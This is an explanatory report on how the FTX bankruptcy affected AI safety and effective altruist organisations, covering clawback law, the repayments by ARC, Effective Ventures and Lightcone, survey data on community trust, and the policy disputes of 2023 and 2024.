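When a company files for bankruptcy in the United States, its property goes into an estate for the benefit of its creditors. The estate's managers can also recover some payments the company made before it filed, which is called a clawback. Clawbacks exist because a failing company may give away assets or pay favored creditors first, leaving less for the others.

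The managers start by searching the company's records for suspicious payments. They ask the recipients what the money was for, and if a recipient will not answer, they can ask the judge for a subpoena. Then they try to negotiate repayment, and if that fails they sue in the bankruptcy court. They normally have two years from the bankruptcy filing to sue, which made the FTX deadline 11 November 2024, although the two sides in a dispute can agree to extend it.

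The shortest time limit applies to preferences, which are payments to someone the company already owed. The estate can recover a preference if the company was insolvent and paid within 90 days before filing, and if the recipient got more than it would have received as a creditor in the bankruptcy. For insiders, such as directors, the limit is a year. This rule rarely applies to gifts, because a gift does not pay off a debt, but it might apply to an instalment of a grant that FTX was already legally bound to pay.

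The law on fraudulent transfers, section 548 of the US Bankruptcy Code, is a greater risk to charities. It covers transfers made in the two years before filing, and it can apply even if the recipient did nothing wrong. The estate can win by proving that the company meant to hinder, delay or defraud its creditors or, without proving intent, by showing that the company was insolvent and did not get "reasonably equivalent value" for its money. State laws contain similar tests and usually reach back about four years, which in this case means to November 2018, before FTX existed.

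A charity has a weak defence against a demand to return a grant, because the defence requires the recipient to have given the donor something of value in exchange. Suppose FTX had paid $100,000 to a shop for computers and $100,000 to a charity for research. If the shop acted in good faith, it can keep the money, because FTX got computers worth about $100,000 that its creditors could later sell. The charity may have done excellent research and spent the money exactly as FTX wished, but it gave FTX nothing that the creditors could sell.

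A 1998 American law shields gifts to charity from claims that do not allege intent to defraud, within limits that depend on the donor's income and past giving. It covers only gifts from individuals, and FTX's grants came from companies and a foundation. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, an AI safety organisation that the FTX estate sued in 2024, thinks Congress should have covered such donors too. In a forum discussion of his case, he wrote that several judges had called for more protection for non-profits after feeling obliged to rule against them.

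Another commenter replied that a wider exemption would not have helped Lightcone much, because the 1998 act gives no protection when the donor meant to defraud creditors. The commenter also warned that if charities could always keep the money, the owners of a sinking company would give it to causes they liked before creditors could reach it. This is a good argument. The law is harsh on a charity that has already spent its grant, but any money the charity keeps comes at the expense of FTX's customers, who were no more to blame.

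### The Center for AI Safety

FTX's lawyers said FTX paid the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, $6.5 million between May and September 2022. Whether the estate could challenge each payment depended on how long before the bankruptcy filing on 11 November 2022 it was made.

| Legal ground | Earliest payment covered | Payments to the centre within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Preference (90 days) | 13 August 2022 | Those from 13 August onwards, if they paid an existing debt |
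| Federal law on fraudulent transfers (two years) | 11 November 2020 | All |
| State laws on fraudulent transfers (usually about four years) | 11 November 2018 | All |

The estate could therefore challenge all $6.5 million as a fraudulent transfer without relying on the 90-day rule. It would mainly have to show that FTX was insolvent by the summer of 2022, which was probably not hard because prosecutors dated the misuse of customers' deposits to 2019.

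On 25 October 2023, FTX's lawyers asked the Delaware bankruptcy court for a subpoena covering the payments and any contracts behind them, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). The centre had reportedly refused to account for the payments voluntarily. It may only have been following legal advice, although the refusal looks evasive. Habryka interviewed several bankruptcy lawyers about similar letters from the estate and recalled that practically all of them told him to wait before replying.

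How the matter ended is unclear. Neither side seems to have announced a repayment, settlement or lawsuit, though the centre could have repaid the money privately.

The request for a subpoena did not accuse the Center for AI Safety of wrongdoing, but it came while Bankman-Fried was on trial and attracted attention outside the legal press. *Hard Numbers*, Nover's list of figures from the week's AI news, included the $6.5 million and described Bankman-Fried as a devotee of effective altruism. Readers who had never heard of the centre would have first learned of it as a group that had taken money from a man on trial for fraud.

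### Recipients that paid the money back

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) made the clearest moral case for repayment. In 2022 it recognised that FTX's victims had a moral claim to its $1.25 million grant and promised to set the money aside until it could return it responsibly. It added that it might change its mind if the victims unexpectedly got everything back by other means. ARC said the decision was easy because it had not spent most of the grant and had other supporters happy to fill the gap. It returned the grant in 2024, after deducting its legal and administrative expenses.

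ARC thought repayment was a harder question for organisations that had already spent the money, especially on projects they would not otherwise have started. To repay FTX, they would have to ask new donors to compensate the victims of a fraud instead of funding AI safety research. Those donors might reasonably prefer to help FTX's customers directly, or not at all.

Individuals had a similar problem on a smaller scale. *Aceso Under Glass FTX golden geese and the widow's mite* is a grantee's account of deciding what to do with the remaining $6,000 of an FTX grant. One reader distinguished between people who had worked for their grants and charities that had passed the money on to their cause. If a fraudster gives $500,000 to a cancer charity, and the charity spends it on cancer research, repaying the sum later leaves the charity roughly where it would have been without the gift, whereas a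 person who repays a year's grant has worked that year for nothing. The distinction seems right in principle, but the charity still has to pay its staff from whatever money is left.

Effective Ventures made the largest repayment of any effective altruist organisation. According to *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV*, its British and American charities paid the FTX estate $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The British charity's share was $4,246,503, according to the Charity Commission's report, quoted in *habryka's quick takes*, so the American charity's share was $22.54 million.

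Effective Ventures said that the settlement money had either come from FTX originally or came from donors who knew about and supported this use. Its projects could therefore assure new donors that their gifts would not go to FTX's creditors. The settlement also made it easier to break up the group, because no project would leave facing an unresolved claim. Effective Ventures thus had good practical reasons to pay in full, whatever its trustees thought they owed the victims.

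Stanford University, where Bankman-Fried's father taught law, said it would return more than $5.5 million in FTX donations, according to Blockworks' *Stanford University to return FTX donations worth $5.5M*. FTX's lawyers alleged that the father had breached his duties to the companies by directing their money to his employer. Stanford had also removed its announcement of a $1.5 million Future Fund grant for work on preventing pandemics, according to Devex. A rich university with many other donors can give up a few million dollars to end an embarrassing association more easily than most AI safety groups could.

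Most recipients seem to have said nothing in public. *How FTX's collapse impacts AI* reports that people at AI groups with FTX money told the press they feared clawbacks, but only anonymously. Silence made sense because a public promise to repay weakens a charity's position in negotiations, and the estate was unlikely to pay lawyers to pursue a student over a $3,000 summer grant.

Some larger recipients may also have gained by resisting. *FTX Ends 6 Suits Over Political Donations In Ch. 11* (Wittenberg, 2025) reports that in July 2025 the estate agreed to drop its lawsuits against six political organisations over about $28.75 million in donations. The six groups may not have kept all the money, since a dismissal can follow a private settlement, but the estate's lawsuits did not always end in a judgment for the full amount.

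### Lightcone's lawsuit

Lightcone Infrastructure runs LessWrong, a website where people write about AI safety and human reasoning, and the AI Alignment Forum, which is for researchers. It received about $4 million in FTX grants in 2022 and had spent almost all of it by the time of the collapse, according to Habryka. He offered the estate about $700,000, or 17.5% of what Lightcone had received, out of the roughly $900,000 it had left. The estate rejected this without making a counter-offer.

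On 13 May 2024 the estate sued Lightcone and its legal parent, a charity called the Center for Applied Rationality, for fraudulent transfers. PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024), a copy of the court docket, also lists Lightcone Rose Garden, the company that held Lightcone's property in Berkeley, as a defendant. All the payments were made between March and October 2022, well within the two-year limit.

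The FTX estate sought about $4.9 million from Lightcone, including a $1 million deposit FTX had paid for Lightcone's purchase of a hotel called the Rose Garden Inn. Habryka said Lightcone had never possessed this money. An escrow company held the deposit until the sale was complete and was then supposed to return it to FTX. But the sale closed on 4 November 2022, a week before the bankruptcy, and the escrow company could no longer reach anyone at FTX.

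A reader asked why Lightcone had not returned the grants, given how often Habryka had criticised other effective altruists over FTX. Habryka answered that by the time the fraud became clear, the money was gone or committed under contracts, and that Lightcone was in debt for much of 2023. He had asked his two largest funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, for money to give to FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy declined, and the other fund gave barely enough to cover what Lightcone already owed.

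Habryka was less confident about not answering the estate's letters. He admitted ignoring some of them for months in 2023 while he looked for a lawyer. He later thought the advice to wait had been something of a mistake. He also thought "my lawyer told me so" was generally a bad excuse for immoral behaviour, though he did not feel very guilty about his own case.

Protos' *FTX chasing $5M spent on ‘right-wing’ conference venue* (2024) reported the claim that Lightcone had ignored the estate, along with The Guardian's report that supporters of eugenics and "scientific racism" had spoken at events in the former hotel. Habryka denied that any FTX money had gone into the hotel purchase. The speakers had nothing to do with FTX, but the lawsuit put Lightcone in the news and gave reporters a reason to cover both subjects together.

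The two sides later settled for $1.7 million, a little over 40% of the grants. Habryka (2024), in *The Lightcone is nothing without its people*, wrote that legal fees had used up another 15% of what FTX gave, which would be around $600,000. Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and the fund's parent organisation paid the settlement but treated most of it as an advance on future donations. Tallinn will pay only half of any grant that his advisers recommend for Lightcone until the withheld halves add up to $1.29 million. If they recommend $1 million a year, this will take more than two and a half years.

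| Recipient | Received from FTX | Repaid |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Research Center | $1.25 million | All, less expenses |
| Effective Ventures | $26.8 million in 2022 | All |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | About $4 million | $1.7 million |
| Stanford University | More than $5.5 million | Pledged to return it |
| Center for AI Safety | At least $6.5 million | Unclear |

Lightcone repaid a smaller share of its grants than ARC or Effective Ventures, but its repayment and legal fees together came to around 57% of those grants. Habryka wrote that the case had taken up most of his energy for a year.

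### Who replaced the money

In November 2022, Open Philanthropy announced that it might support organisations affected by the collapse, and that month it awarded the Center for AI Safety $5.16 million (Open Philanthropy, *Center for AI Safety*, 2022). It gave the center another $4.03 million in April 2023 (Good Ventures, *Center for AI Safety*, 2023) and $1.87 million in October 2023. These grants totalled about $11 million in a year, enough to repay FTX's $6.5 million and have $4.5 million left.

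ARC received $1.25 million from Open Philanthropy, the same amount ARC had set aside for FTX's creditors. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center* dates the grant to November 2022. It is unclear whether the grant was meant to replace the FTX money. ARC said that other supporters would fill the gap, but Open Philanthropy had already funded ARC in March 2022 and spread the new grant over two years, so it might have given the money anyway.

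Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety exit grant October 2023* (2023) describes the centre's October 2023 grant as an "exit grant" meant to cover about a year of operations. FTX's lawyers asked for their subpoena in the same month, but this is weak evidence that Open Philanthropy was leaving because of FTX. Open Philanthropy had made its first large grant to the centre just as FTX was collapsing, when the association was most embarrassing, and it did not cite FTX as a reason for stopping.

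The centre received far more money after the collapse than it lost. Cause IQ, a database of non-profits' tax filings, gives its revenue for 2022 as $6.66 million, and Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety* (2026) gives $16.1 million for 2023. The 2022 figure is oddly low, because FTX's payments and Open Philanthropy's November grant total $11.66 million. The centre may have recorded part of the new grant in 2023, or treated FTX's payments as money it might have to repay.

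Lightcone did much worse. It had depended on the Future Fund, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The Future Fund was gone, Open Philanthropy had stopped its support, and half of the remaining fund's grants were going towards the settlement. Habryka estimated very roughly that Lightcone could count on one sixth of its former funding. Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb, who had made fortunes in cryptocurrency, each gave $1 million in 2023 and helped it survive. Its annual budget still fell from about $8 million to $3 million.

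Open Philanthropy's withdrawal is harder to attribute to FTX. Habryka wrote that its staff still thought LessWrong well worth funding, but that it was avoiding projects that might damage the reputation of its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz. In particular, it could no longer use his money for "rationality community building", a large part of Lightcone's work. FTX may have made Moskovitz more cautious, but Lightcone had its own controversies. Habryka was also asking readers for donations, so he had some incentive to say that Open Philanthropy's staff still approved of his work.

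By late 2024 he thought that many new donors wanted to reduce the risks of advanced AI because the technology had improved so quickly, but that trust was lacking, as was a good way to direct the money to useful projects. He was still raising funds in December 2025, when he complained that institutional funders had cut back for political reasons rather than because they doubted the work, according to a summary in Longterm Wiki's *Toss a bitcoin to your Lightcone*. One organisation's appeals cannot show how much money the whole field had in 2025, but they suggest that the loss of the Future Fund was no longer the main obstacle, even for a group that the collapse had hit unusually hard.

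### Whether repayment protected anyone's reputation

In 2023, Lightcone closed the shared offices it ran in Berkeley for AI safety researchers and others. *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?* attributes the closure to lost trust. Habryka said that his confidence in the network of effective altruists and AI safety researchers had fallen greatly over the past year, that FTX had given that decline a "substantial boost", and that he no longer wanted to help the network grow. But Lightcone was also short of money at the time, so the offices might have closed even if he had kept his confidence in the people using them.

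Nobody seems to have measured whether returning FTX's money improved an organisation's reputation, and the available comparisons are poor. ARC attracted much less hostile coverage than Lightcone, but it had received less than a third as much money and did not own a hotel that had hosted controversial guests. Effective Ventures repaid everything and still faced calls for a public investigation in July 2024, because the money was not its critics' main complaint. Funders do not seem to have required repayment before giving support. Open Philanthropy supported both ARC and the Center for AI Safety in November 2022, long before ARC returned its grant.

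An early promise to repay most likely helped by giving the estate no reason to go to court. Legal filings publicised the Center for AI Safety's and Lightcone's links to FTX, and both might have avoided those filings by cooperating sooner. ARC's promise probably spared it such publicity, and ARC could afford to make it because it still had most of the money.

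## Trust and participation within the movement in the first year

Nobody seems to have surveyed opinion of ARC, Redwood Research or other AI safety groups in the months after the collapse. Researchers did measure how effective altruists felt about their own movement, from which many of those groups hired. If members lost faith in the movement or stopped bringing in new people, AI safety groups would have fewer people to hire, even if nobody thought worse of AI safety itself.

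### The December 2022 survey

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation in the movement, had already begun its 2022 survey of effective altruists when FTX collapsed. In December it added questions about FTX with CEA's help. People who had finished the main survey could answer them through a separate link (*Announcing FTX Community Response Survey*, 2022).

In Rethink Priorities' *FTX Community Response Survey Results* (2023), David Moss and Willem Sleegers analysed 1,312 responses, 1,012 from the main survey and 300 from a separate link. They said in the comments that 80.1% of the people who reached the FTX questions in the main survey agreed to answer them. Before Rethink Priorities added those questions, 83.1% had agreed to answer a different set of optional questions, so few people seem to have avoided the subject.

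The 300 people who used the link are a less reliable sample. Judging from the published figures, about 2,300 people had finished the main survey before the new questions appeared, and only about one in eight came back to answer them. People with strong feelings about FTX were probably the most likely to return, while anyone who had already left the movement in disgust probably did not take the survey. Rethink Priorities acknowledged both problems, which bias the results in opposite directions.

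Respondents rated their current satisfaction with the community on a 10-point scale and recalled how satisfied they had been at the start of November. The average fell by 0.54 points and the median fell from 8 to 7, which is probably why later summaries give a drop of "0.5-1 points". An average fall of half a point could mean, for example, that half the respondents lowered their rating by one point and the rest kept theirs the same.

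Rethink Priorities' main survey opened before the collapse, so the researchers could compare satisfaction ratings from before and after it instead of relying on people's memories of how they had felt, which are unreliable, especially after a scandal. Satisfaction fell after the news broke, among both highly involved members and those on the fringe. Sleegers and Moss's *EA Survey 2022* reports an average of 6.95 among people who answered after the collapse, compared with 7.26 in 2020.

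One reader thought satisfaction had been falling slightly even before November, which would have suggested a cause other than the collapse. Sleegers replied that the apparent decline came mostly from fitting a smooth curve to all the answers, because the low ratings at the end pulled down the earlier part of the curve. The decline disappeared when he used only answers from before 9 November.

The other questions asked directly about FTX's effects.

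| Reaction to the FTX crisis | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Had concerns about central organisations such as CEA, Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours | 58% |
| Had concerns about the community and its norms | 55% |
| Had concerns about the leaders of the central organisations | 48% |
| Were less likely to associate themselves publicly with effective altruism | 38% |
| Had lost substantial trust in the movement's leaders or public figures | 31% |
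| Had concerns about the movement's principles or philosophy | 25% |

The question about lost trust did not cover employees of FTX and Alameda, so the 31% had lost trust in people other than Bankman-Fried and his colleagues. Large majorities still tended to trust each of the three organisations covered by the survey. Respondents trusted Open Philanthropy most, 80,000 Hours slightly less and CEA least.

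### Why people disagreed about the results

Moss and Sleegers called the fall in satisfaction statistically significant but small. They found it encouraging that the average rating was still positive and that more respondents thought the community had responded well (47%) than disagreed (21%). They also found it somewhat reassuring that only a quarter had new doubts about the movement's principles. Ben West, then interim head of CEA, went further in June 2023 and wrote that the crash had not affected sentiment towards effective altruism very much overall. He based this partly on surveys of students and the general public, most of whom had never heard of the movement.

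Many readers thought these conclusions were too optimistic. One pointed out that surveys of this kind nearly always produce averages between about 7 and 9.5, because people who would rate a community at 3 have usually left it. A fall of 0.54 points is over 20% of that range, compared with only 6% of the full range from 1 to 10.

The pseudonymous writer AnonymousEAForumAccount, who later called for an independent investigation of the movement's leaders, was more worried about the 38% who had become less willing to associate with effective altruism, a figure Rethink Priorities had left out of its summary. About half of them had agreed or strongly agreed that they were less willing, and the rest had agreed more weakly.

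The critics had the better argument, although most members had indeed kept their faith in the ideas. Satisfaction is a vague measure, and someone can be half a point less satisfied without doing anything differently. The greater risk was that over a third of members had become reluctant to mention the movement in public, because it grows largely through members recommending it to friends and colleagues.

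The survey may also have understated the loss of trust. One respondent complained that strong wording such as "very different" and "significant time" discouraged him from choosing the ends of the scale. The question about leaders covered only a substantial loss of trust, so it would have missed people who had just become warier. The survey also closed more than two months before TIME reported that leaders had received repeated warnings about Bankman-Fried. Some respondents who still trusted those leaders in December may have changed their minds after the report in March.

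### What people did in 2023

*How has FTX's collapse impacted EA?* (AnonymousEAForumAccount, October 2023) compiled public data on participation in the movement. Much of the data came from CEA and from EA Funds, which pools donations and distributes them as grants. The data also covered Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities.

| Measure | Before the collapse | After the collapse |
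|---|---|---|
| Subscribers to the EA Newsletter | Gain of 289 a month, June 2020 to November 2022 | Loss of 153 a month, December 2022 to September 2023 |
| New Giving What We Can pledges | 2022 level | About 70% lower in 2023 |
| Monthly donors to EA Funds | Continuous year-on-year growth | About 10% below the previous year in early 2023, and about 20% below by September |
| Rise in EA Funds donors from November to December | 36% on average over five years | 6% in 2022 |
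| Monthly logged-in users of the EA Forum | Up 143% in the year to October 2022 | Almost unchanged in the year to August 2023 |

Donors reacted quickly to the collapse. For every 100 people who give in November, about 136 normally give in December, when many people make their yearly donations. In 2022 only 106 did, 22% fewer than expected from the November count. The real shortfall may have been larger, since some donors had probably already held back in the second half of November.

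The newsletter probably lost fewer subscribers than the figure suggests. Angelina Li, who maintained CEA's data, replied that an error had made the subscriber count for September 2023 too low by about 600. If AnonymousEAForumAccount used the faulty number, as seems likely, the correction reduces the average loss from 153 subscribers a month to about 86. Li thought it more accurate to say that the total had been flat since the middle of 2023. That was still a big change, because the newsletter had previously grown steadily for more than two years.

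The pledge figure also has weaknesses. AnonymousEAForumAccount knew only that Giving What We Can had gained 131 pledges between April and September 2023, and spread them evenly over the six months. Luke Freeman, who led the organisation, wrote in the comments on *How has FTX's collapse impacted EA?* that pledges always rise and fall sharply with publicity and the time of year, so the chosen periods exaggerated the decline. But his daily figures showed new pledges and new donors dropping quite sharply in mid-November 2022. He thought FTX had done much more damage than most effective altruists recognised, though less than the compilation suggested.

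Visits to the movement's main website almost doubled in November 2022, but many of the visitors were probably interested in the scandal. In the first three months of 2022, only one of the 19 searches that Google listed as related to "effective altruism" was clearly negative. By the summer of 2023, eight of 19 were, including "effective altruism cult", and four of those concerned FTX directly. Meanwhile, the page that introduced the movement to newcomers had its lowest traffic since 2017.

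### Whether FTX caused the decline

AnonymousEAForumAccount wanted to establish what had happened before anyone debated the causes, but still called FTX's effect on donors "obvious". Several commenters objected that other events could explain the same figures.

The most important of these was reduced outreach. Effective Ventures, the legal parent of Giving What We Can, told it to pause its year-end campaigns as part of the legal response to the bankruptcy. CEA and other organisations also cut back their publicity. Fewer people will sign a pledge if nobody asks them to, whatever they think of Bankman-Fried. Some of the decline was therefore unrelated to trust, although the FTX collapse still contributed to it by causing the pause.

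The loss of FTX's money would have had a similar effect. The Future Fund had spent heavily on effective altruism itself, and when a movement loses such a large funder, it runs fewer events and introductory courses, and fewer people join.

Donors had also become poorer. Bitcoin lost about two-thirds of its value between November 2021 and October 2022, and inflation was high in many countries. Freeman said that large donations to Giving What We Can had fallen since early 2022, when markets began to fall, because many of its larger donors had made their money in technology or finance. Someone involved in running EA Funds, discussing an analysis of its grants titled *EA Funds*, guessed that its global health fund was also losing donors to newer competitors.

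Publicity in 2022 made 2023 look worse by comparison. MacAskill published *What We Owe the Future*, his book on longtermism, in August 2022. By October, monthly visits to the movement's main website had risen to about 50,000, from the usual 10,000 to 20,000. Interest would have fallen after the publicity ended even without the FTX collapse. Traffic to the introductory page may have been falling since February 2022, with the book interrupting the decline, but a technical fault made that spring's data unreliable.

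Further controversies followed in early 2023. The philosopher Nick Bostrom apologised for an offensive old email, a case of sexual misconduct involving a prominent member became public, and people argued about the purchase of Wytham Abbey, a historic house near Oxford, as a conference venue. Freeman thought these events and FTX had made each other worse. That is plausible, because members who doubted the leaders' judgement after FTX would be less inclined to excuse the next mistake.

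AnonymousEAForumAccount replied that FTX was still the best explanation because of the timing and breadth of the decline. Cryptocurrency had been falling for a year and inflation had been high for longer, yet the number of donors kept growing until the month after the bankruptcy. A fall in crypto prices might explain why people gave less, but it could hardly explain why they also spent less time on an online forum.

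The timing is strong evidence against inflation and crypto prices as the main causes, but much weaker evidence against a reduction in outreach, which also began in November 2022. The measures that declined partly depend on one another, which makes the breadth of the decline less informative. Bella, who worked on outreach at 80,000 Hours, pointed out that people mainly signed up for the newsletter through the introductory page, so fewer visits would themselves reduce subscriptions. Forum use is better evidence of a change in members' attitudes because regular users do not rely on advertising to find the forum.

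Another commenter, Jason, argued that the figures understated the damage, because public interest in the dangers of AI grew enormously in 2023 and a movement that had worked on the subject for years should have benefited. He compared the movement to a company whose shares stay flat while the rest of its industry rises by 35%.

The collapse of FTX was probably the main cause of the decline, but nobody has separated the effect of lost trust from the effects of cancelled campaigns and missing money. The best evidence that trust mattered is Freeman's report that his most enthusiastic supporters, including well-known ones, had become less willing to recommend the pledge to others. This fits the 38% in the December survey. Freeman worried more about these supporters than about the general public because they were the most likely to have followed the scandal and he relied on them to bring in others.

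### The figures from 80,000 Hours

80,000 Hours did better than the other organisations. Bella reported that visits to its website, new newsletter subscriptions, podcast listening and applications for career advice all dipped in the first half of 2023 and recovered between July and September. She thought lower interest in effective altruism after FTX was plausibly one important reason for the dip. 80,000 Hours had also spent very little on marketing in late 2022, and its numbers had been unusually high before that.

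She suspected that the whole movement was returning to a normal rate of growth. AnonymousEAForumAccount accepted her figures but rejected this interpretation, because rapid growth usually slows gradually, and several of the other measures had suddenly stopped growing or had begun to shrink. This reply is convincing for the newsletter and the number of EA Funds donors, which had both grown for years, but less so for the forum, which could not have kept more than doubling its users every year.

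The recovery at 80,000 Hours suggests that people were still willing to hear about the movement's ideas when someone made an effort to reach them. Bella believed that her team of three was the largest outreach team at any effective altruist organisation. Ben Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, said that applications to the movement's conferences also seemed unaffected, but he was passing on what he had heard and gave no numbers.

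Li combined data from several organisations and estimated that the number of people in the early stages of contact with the movement would grow by about 30% in 2023, after growing by 73% in 2022. West, of CEA, agreed that curiosity about the scandal had inflated the 2022 figure and so exaggerated the slowdown. The estimated growth for 2023 matched the 30% that CEA had traditionally aimed for, but Li also estimated that new Giving What We Can pledges fell by 44% that year. Both estimates could be right, because people who had become slightly wary could easily read a newsletter but put off the more serious commitment of pledging a tenth of their income.

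AnonymousEAForumAccount expected the damage to grow as more people first heard of the movement in connection with fraud, through Bankman-Fried's trial and the books and films about him. Li, McCurdy and colleagues reported in *CEA is growing again* that CEA's programmes had 25% more people in 2025, so the damage did not grow indefinitely.

### What this meant for AI safety organisations

The members most likely to work on AI safety reacted more mildly than other members. In the December survey, respondents who gave more priority to longtermist causes, which included AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons, reported fewer concerns about FTX. They also trusted Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours more, and were less likely to say they would distance themselves from the movement. Respondents who gave more priority to global poverty and mental health were more concerned.

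Although longtermists gave milder answers about FTX, their satisfaction with the community fell by about as much as everyone else's. Sleegers and Moss found that longtermists were generally more satisfied with the community and more likely to expect to stay in it, so their milder answers may partly reflect loyalty that predated the collapse. One reader suggested that if the less forgiving members left, the movement would become smaller and more longtermist. A larger share of the remaining members would then be interested in the work of AI safety organisations, but those organisations would have fewer members to recruit from.

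80,000 Hours was probably the most important organisation in the October compilation for AI safety, because it advised people directly on careers in the field. Its recovery by the autumn of 2023 suggests that the supply of applicants did not collapse. Apollo Research was founded that year to test AI models for dangerous behaviour. *There should be more AI safety orgs* (Apollo Research) estimated that Apollo's current applicants alone could staff a handful of new organisations, and noted that training programmes in the field were turning away many strong candidates. Because there were more good applicants than jobs, AI safety could lose some recruits and still fill its posts.

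In 2023 Justen, Base and Li, who worked at CEA, surveyed AI safety experts before a meeting of the movement's organisers. The 19 who replied especially wanted more information security specialists, policymakers and established researchers. A scandal might put off such senior people more easily than students, because they have reputations to protect and plenty of other work. Thirteen of the experts also judged how effective altruism was seen by people outside it who did important AI safety work. Their answers were evenly split between favourable and unfavourable, with several neutral. But CEA had chosen experts its own staff knew, and there was no earlier survey to compare the answers with.

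Donations are even harder to interpret. The closest measure in the October compilation is donations to the Long-Term Future Fund, a part of EA Funds that supports a lot of AI safety research. The fund received $1.3 million in the first eight months of 2023 and $875,000 in September alone. A few large gifts could have turned a terrible year into a fairly good one, so the total is weak evidence of how most donors felt.

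Participation in effective altruism is also an imperfect measure of support for AI safety, because people could leave one without leaving the other. In December 2022, more respondents had become reluctant to associate publicly with effective altruism than had come to doubt its principles. A student who cancelled the newsletter, stopped calling herself an effective altruist and took a job in AI safety would have appeared in the October figures only as a lost subscriber.

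## AI safety organisations in policy disputes, 2023 and 2024

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, which had taken $6.5 million from FTX the year before, published a one-sentence statement calling on the world to give the risk of extinction from AI the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). So did Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Meta's leaders did not sign. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories from the field.

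Any of these people could have refused to sign without explaining why, and six months after the bankruptcy the centre's link to FTX would have been a good reason to refuse. Their signatures are fairly strong evidence that the link had not made the centre an embarrassing partner. The signatures are weaker evidence that these people trusted the centre, because they endorsed a sentence and gave the centre no money or authority. Some may not have known about FTX's payments, which FTX's lawyers did not take to court until that October.

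Governments were also starting to take AI safety seriously. On 1 and 2 November 2023 Britain hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration acknowledging AI's potential for catastrophic harm. Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes that week to test advanced models. In *Reflections on AISI*, the British institute's former chief scientist describes advising most of its research teams, with a focus on catastrophic risk.

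The American institute began with $10 million and no power to regulate, according to *US AI Safety Institute*, but in August 2024 it signed formal agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreements let it test the companies' models before release (Insurance Journal, 2025).

AI safety organisations therefore had more influence a year after the collapse than before it. However, ChatGPT had made AI a major political subject, and they might have gained even more influence without the scandal. Four disputes in 2023 and 2024 show how much their opponents used the FTX scandal against them.

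### What opponents objected to

Opponents of an AI safety organisation could object that it had links to a fraud, that it depended on a few rich donors, or that it was wrong about extinction. Newspaper articles often combined these objections under the label "effective altruism". Only the first counts strictly as reputational contagion from FTX, because the other two would have remained even if Bankman-Fried had been an honest billionaire. People who disliked billionaires paying for policy research would still have objected to his donations, and people who thought extinction from AI was science fiction would still have thought so.

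FTX's collapse may still have made the complaint about donors more convincing. When the Future Fund closed, the field lost its second large source of money and became more dependent on Open Philanthropy.

### Fellows in Congress

*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023) appeared in Politico on 13 October, nearly three weeks before the UK's AI Safety Summit, and covered the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that paid technology experts to work in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. Three senators who led the Senate's work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. A fourth senator, Richard Blumenthal, had proposed that the government license advanced AI, and his fellow had come straight from OpenAI.

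Bordelon mentioned Bankman-Fried once, as the disgraced founder who had made effective altruism famous. He wrote in much more detail about Open Philanthropy's ties to Anthropic. Moskovitz had invested in the company, Karnofsky was married to its president, Daniela Amodei, and another Open Philanthropy official sat on its board. He did not mention FTX's investment of about $500 million in Anthropic, though it would have been an obvious detail for an article about tainted money.

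The critics he interviewed objected to the donors and to the focus on extinction. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight said fellows had a conflict of interest when they worked on laws in which their funder had a stake. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had long chaired the board of a congressional ethics office, wanted full disclosure of who was backing the fellows. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had co-written the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, dismissed the warnings of catastrophe as "speculative science fiction". Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that such warnings would distract Congress from bias, misinformation and threats to privacy. She also thought that licensing would protect the leading companies from competition.

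Remco Zwetsloot, who ran Horizon, replied that the fellowship did not pursue particular policies or select people for their beliefs about AI. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden rich companies like OpenAI but not smaller ones, because the smaller companies were building less dangerous systems.

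Levine was right about companies that never try to build such a model, but not about those that want to catch up. A $10 million licence would take half the money of a rival with $20 million, but would be a negligible expense for OpenAI, which had received $13 billion from Microsoft. Raji's worry was therefore reasonable, but it does not follow that Open Philanthropy wanted licensing in order to enrich Anthropic. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, had publicly opposed licensing that June because it looked like "picking winners".

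The complaint about dependence on a few donors had more substance. Open Philanthropy had given or promised $97 million to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and provided almost all its funding. It had also given more than $15 million that spring to the RAND Corporation, another think tank. Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher, had circulated a licensing proposal that he said about 40 congressional staff had seen. He asked recipients to keep it off the public internet, which RAND said was because the document was not final. A 2022 Open Philanthropy document also weakens Zwetsloot's assurance about the selection of fellows. In it, Open Philanthropy invited fellows who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, although it said they did not need any particular worldview.

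Fortune (2023), in its retelling of the story, described Horizon as "covertly wielding influence across Washington". This was an exaggeration, because Horizon listed its fellows and their placements on its website. A few days later, Matsakis (2023) reported in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* that several well-funded AI policy groups had recently opened there, most of them linked to effective altruism. The movement was evidently still expanding in Washington almost a year after the bankruptcy.

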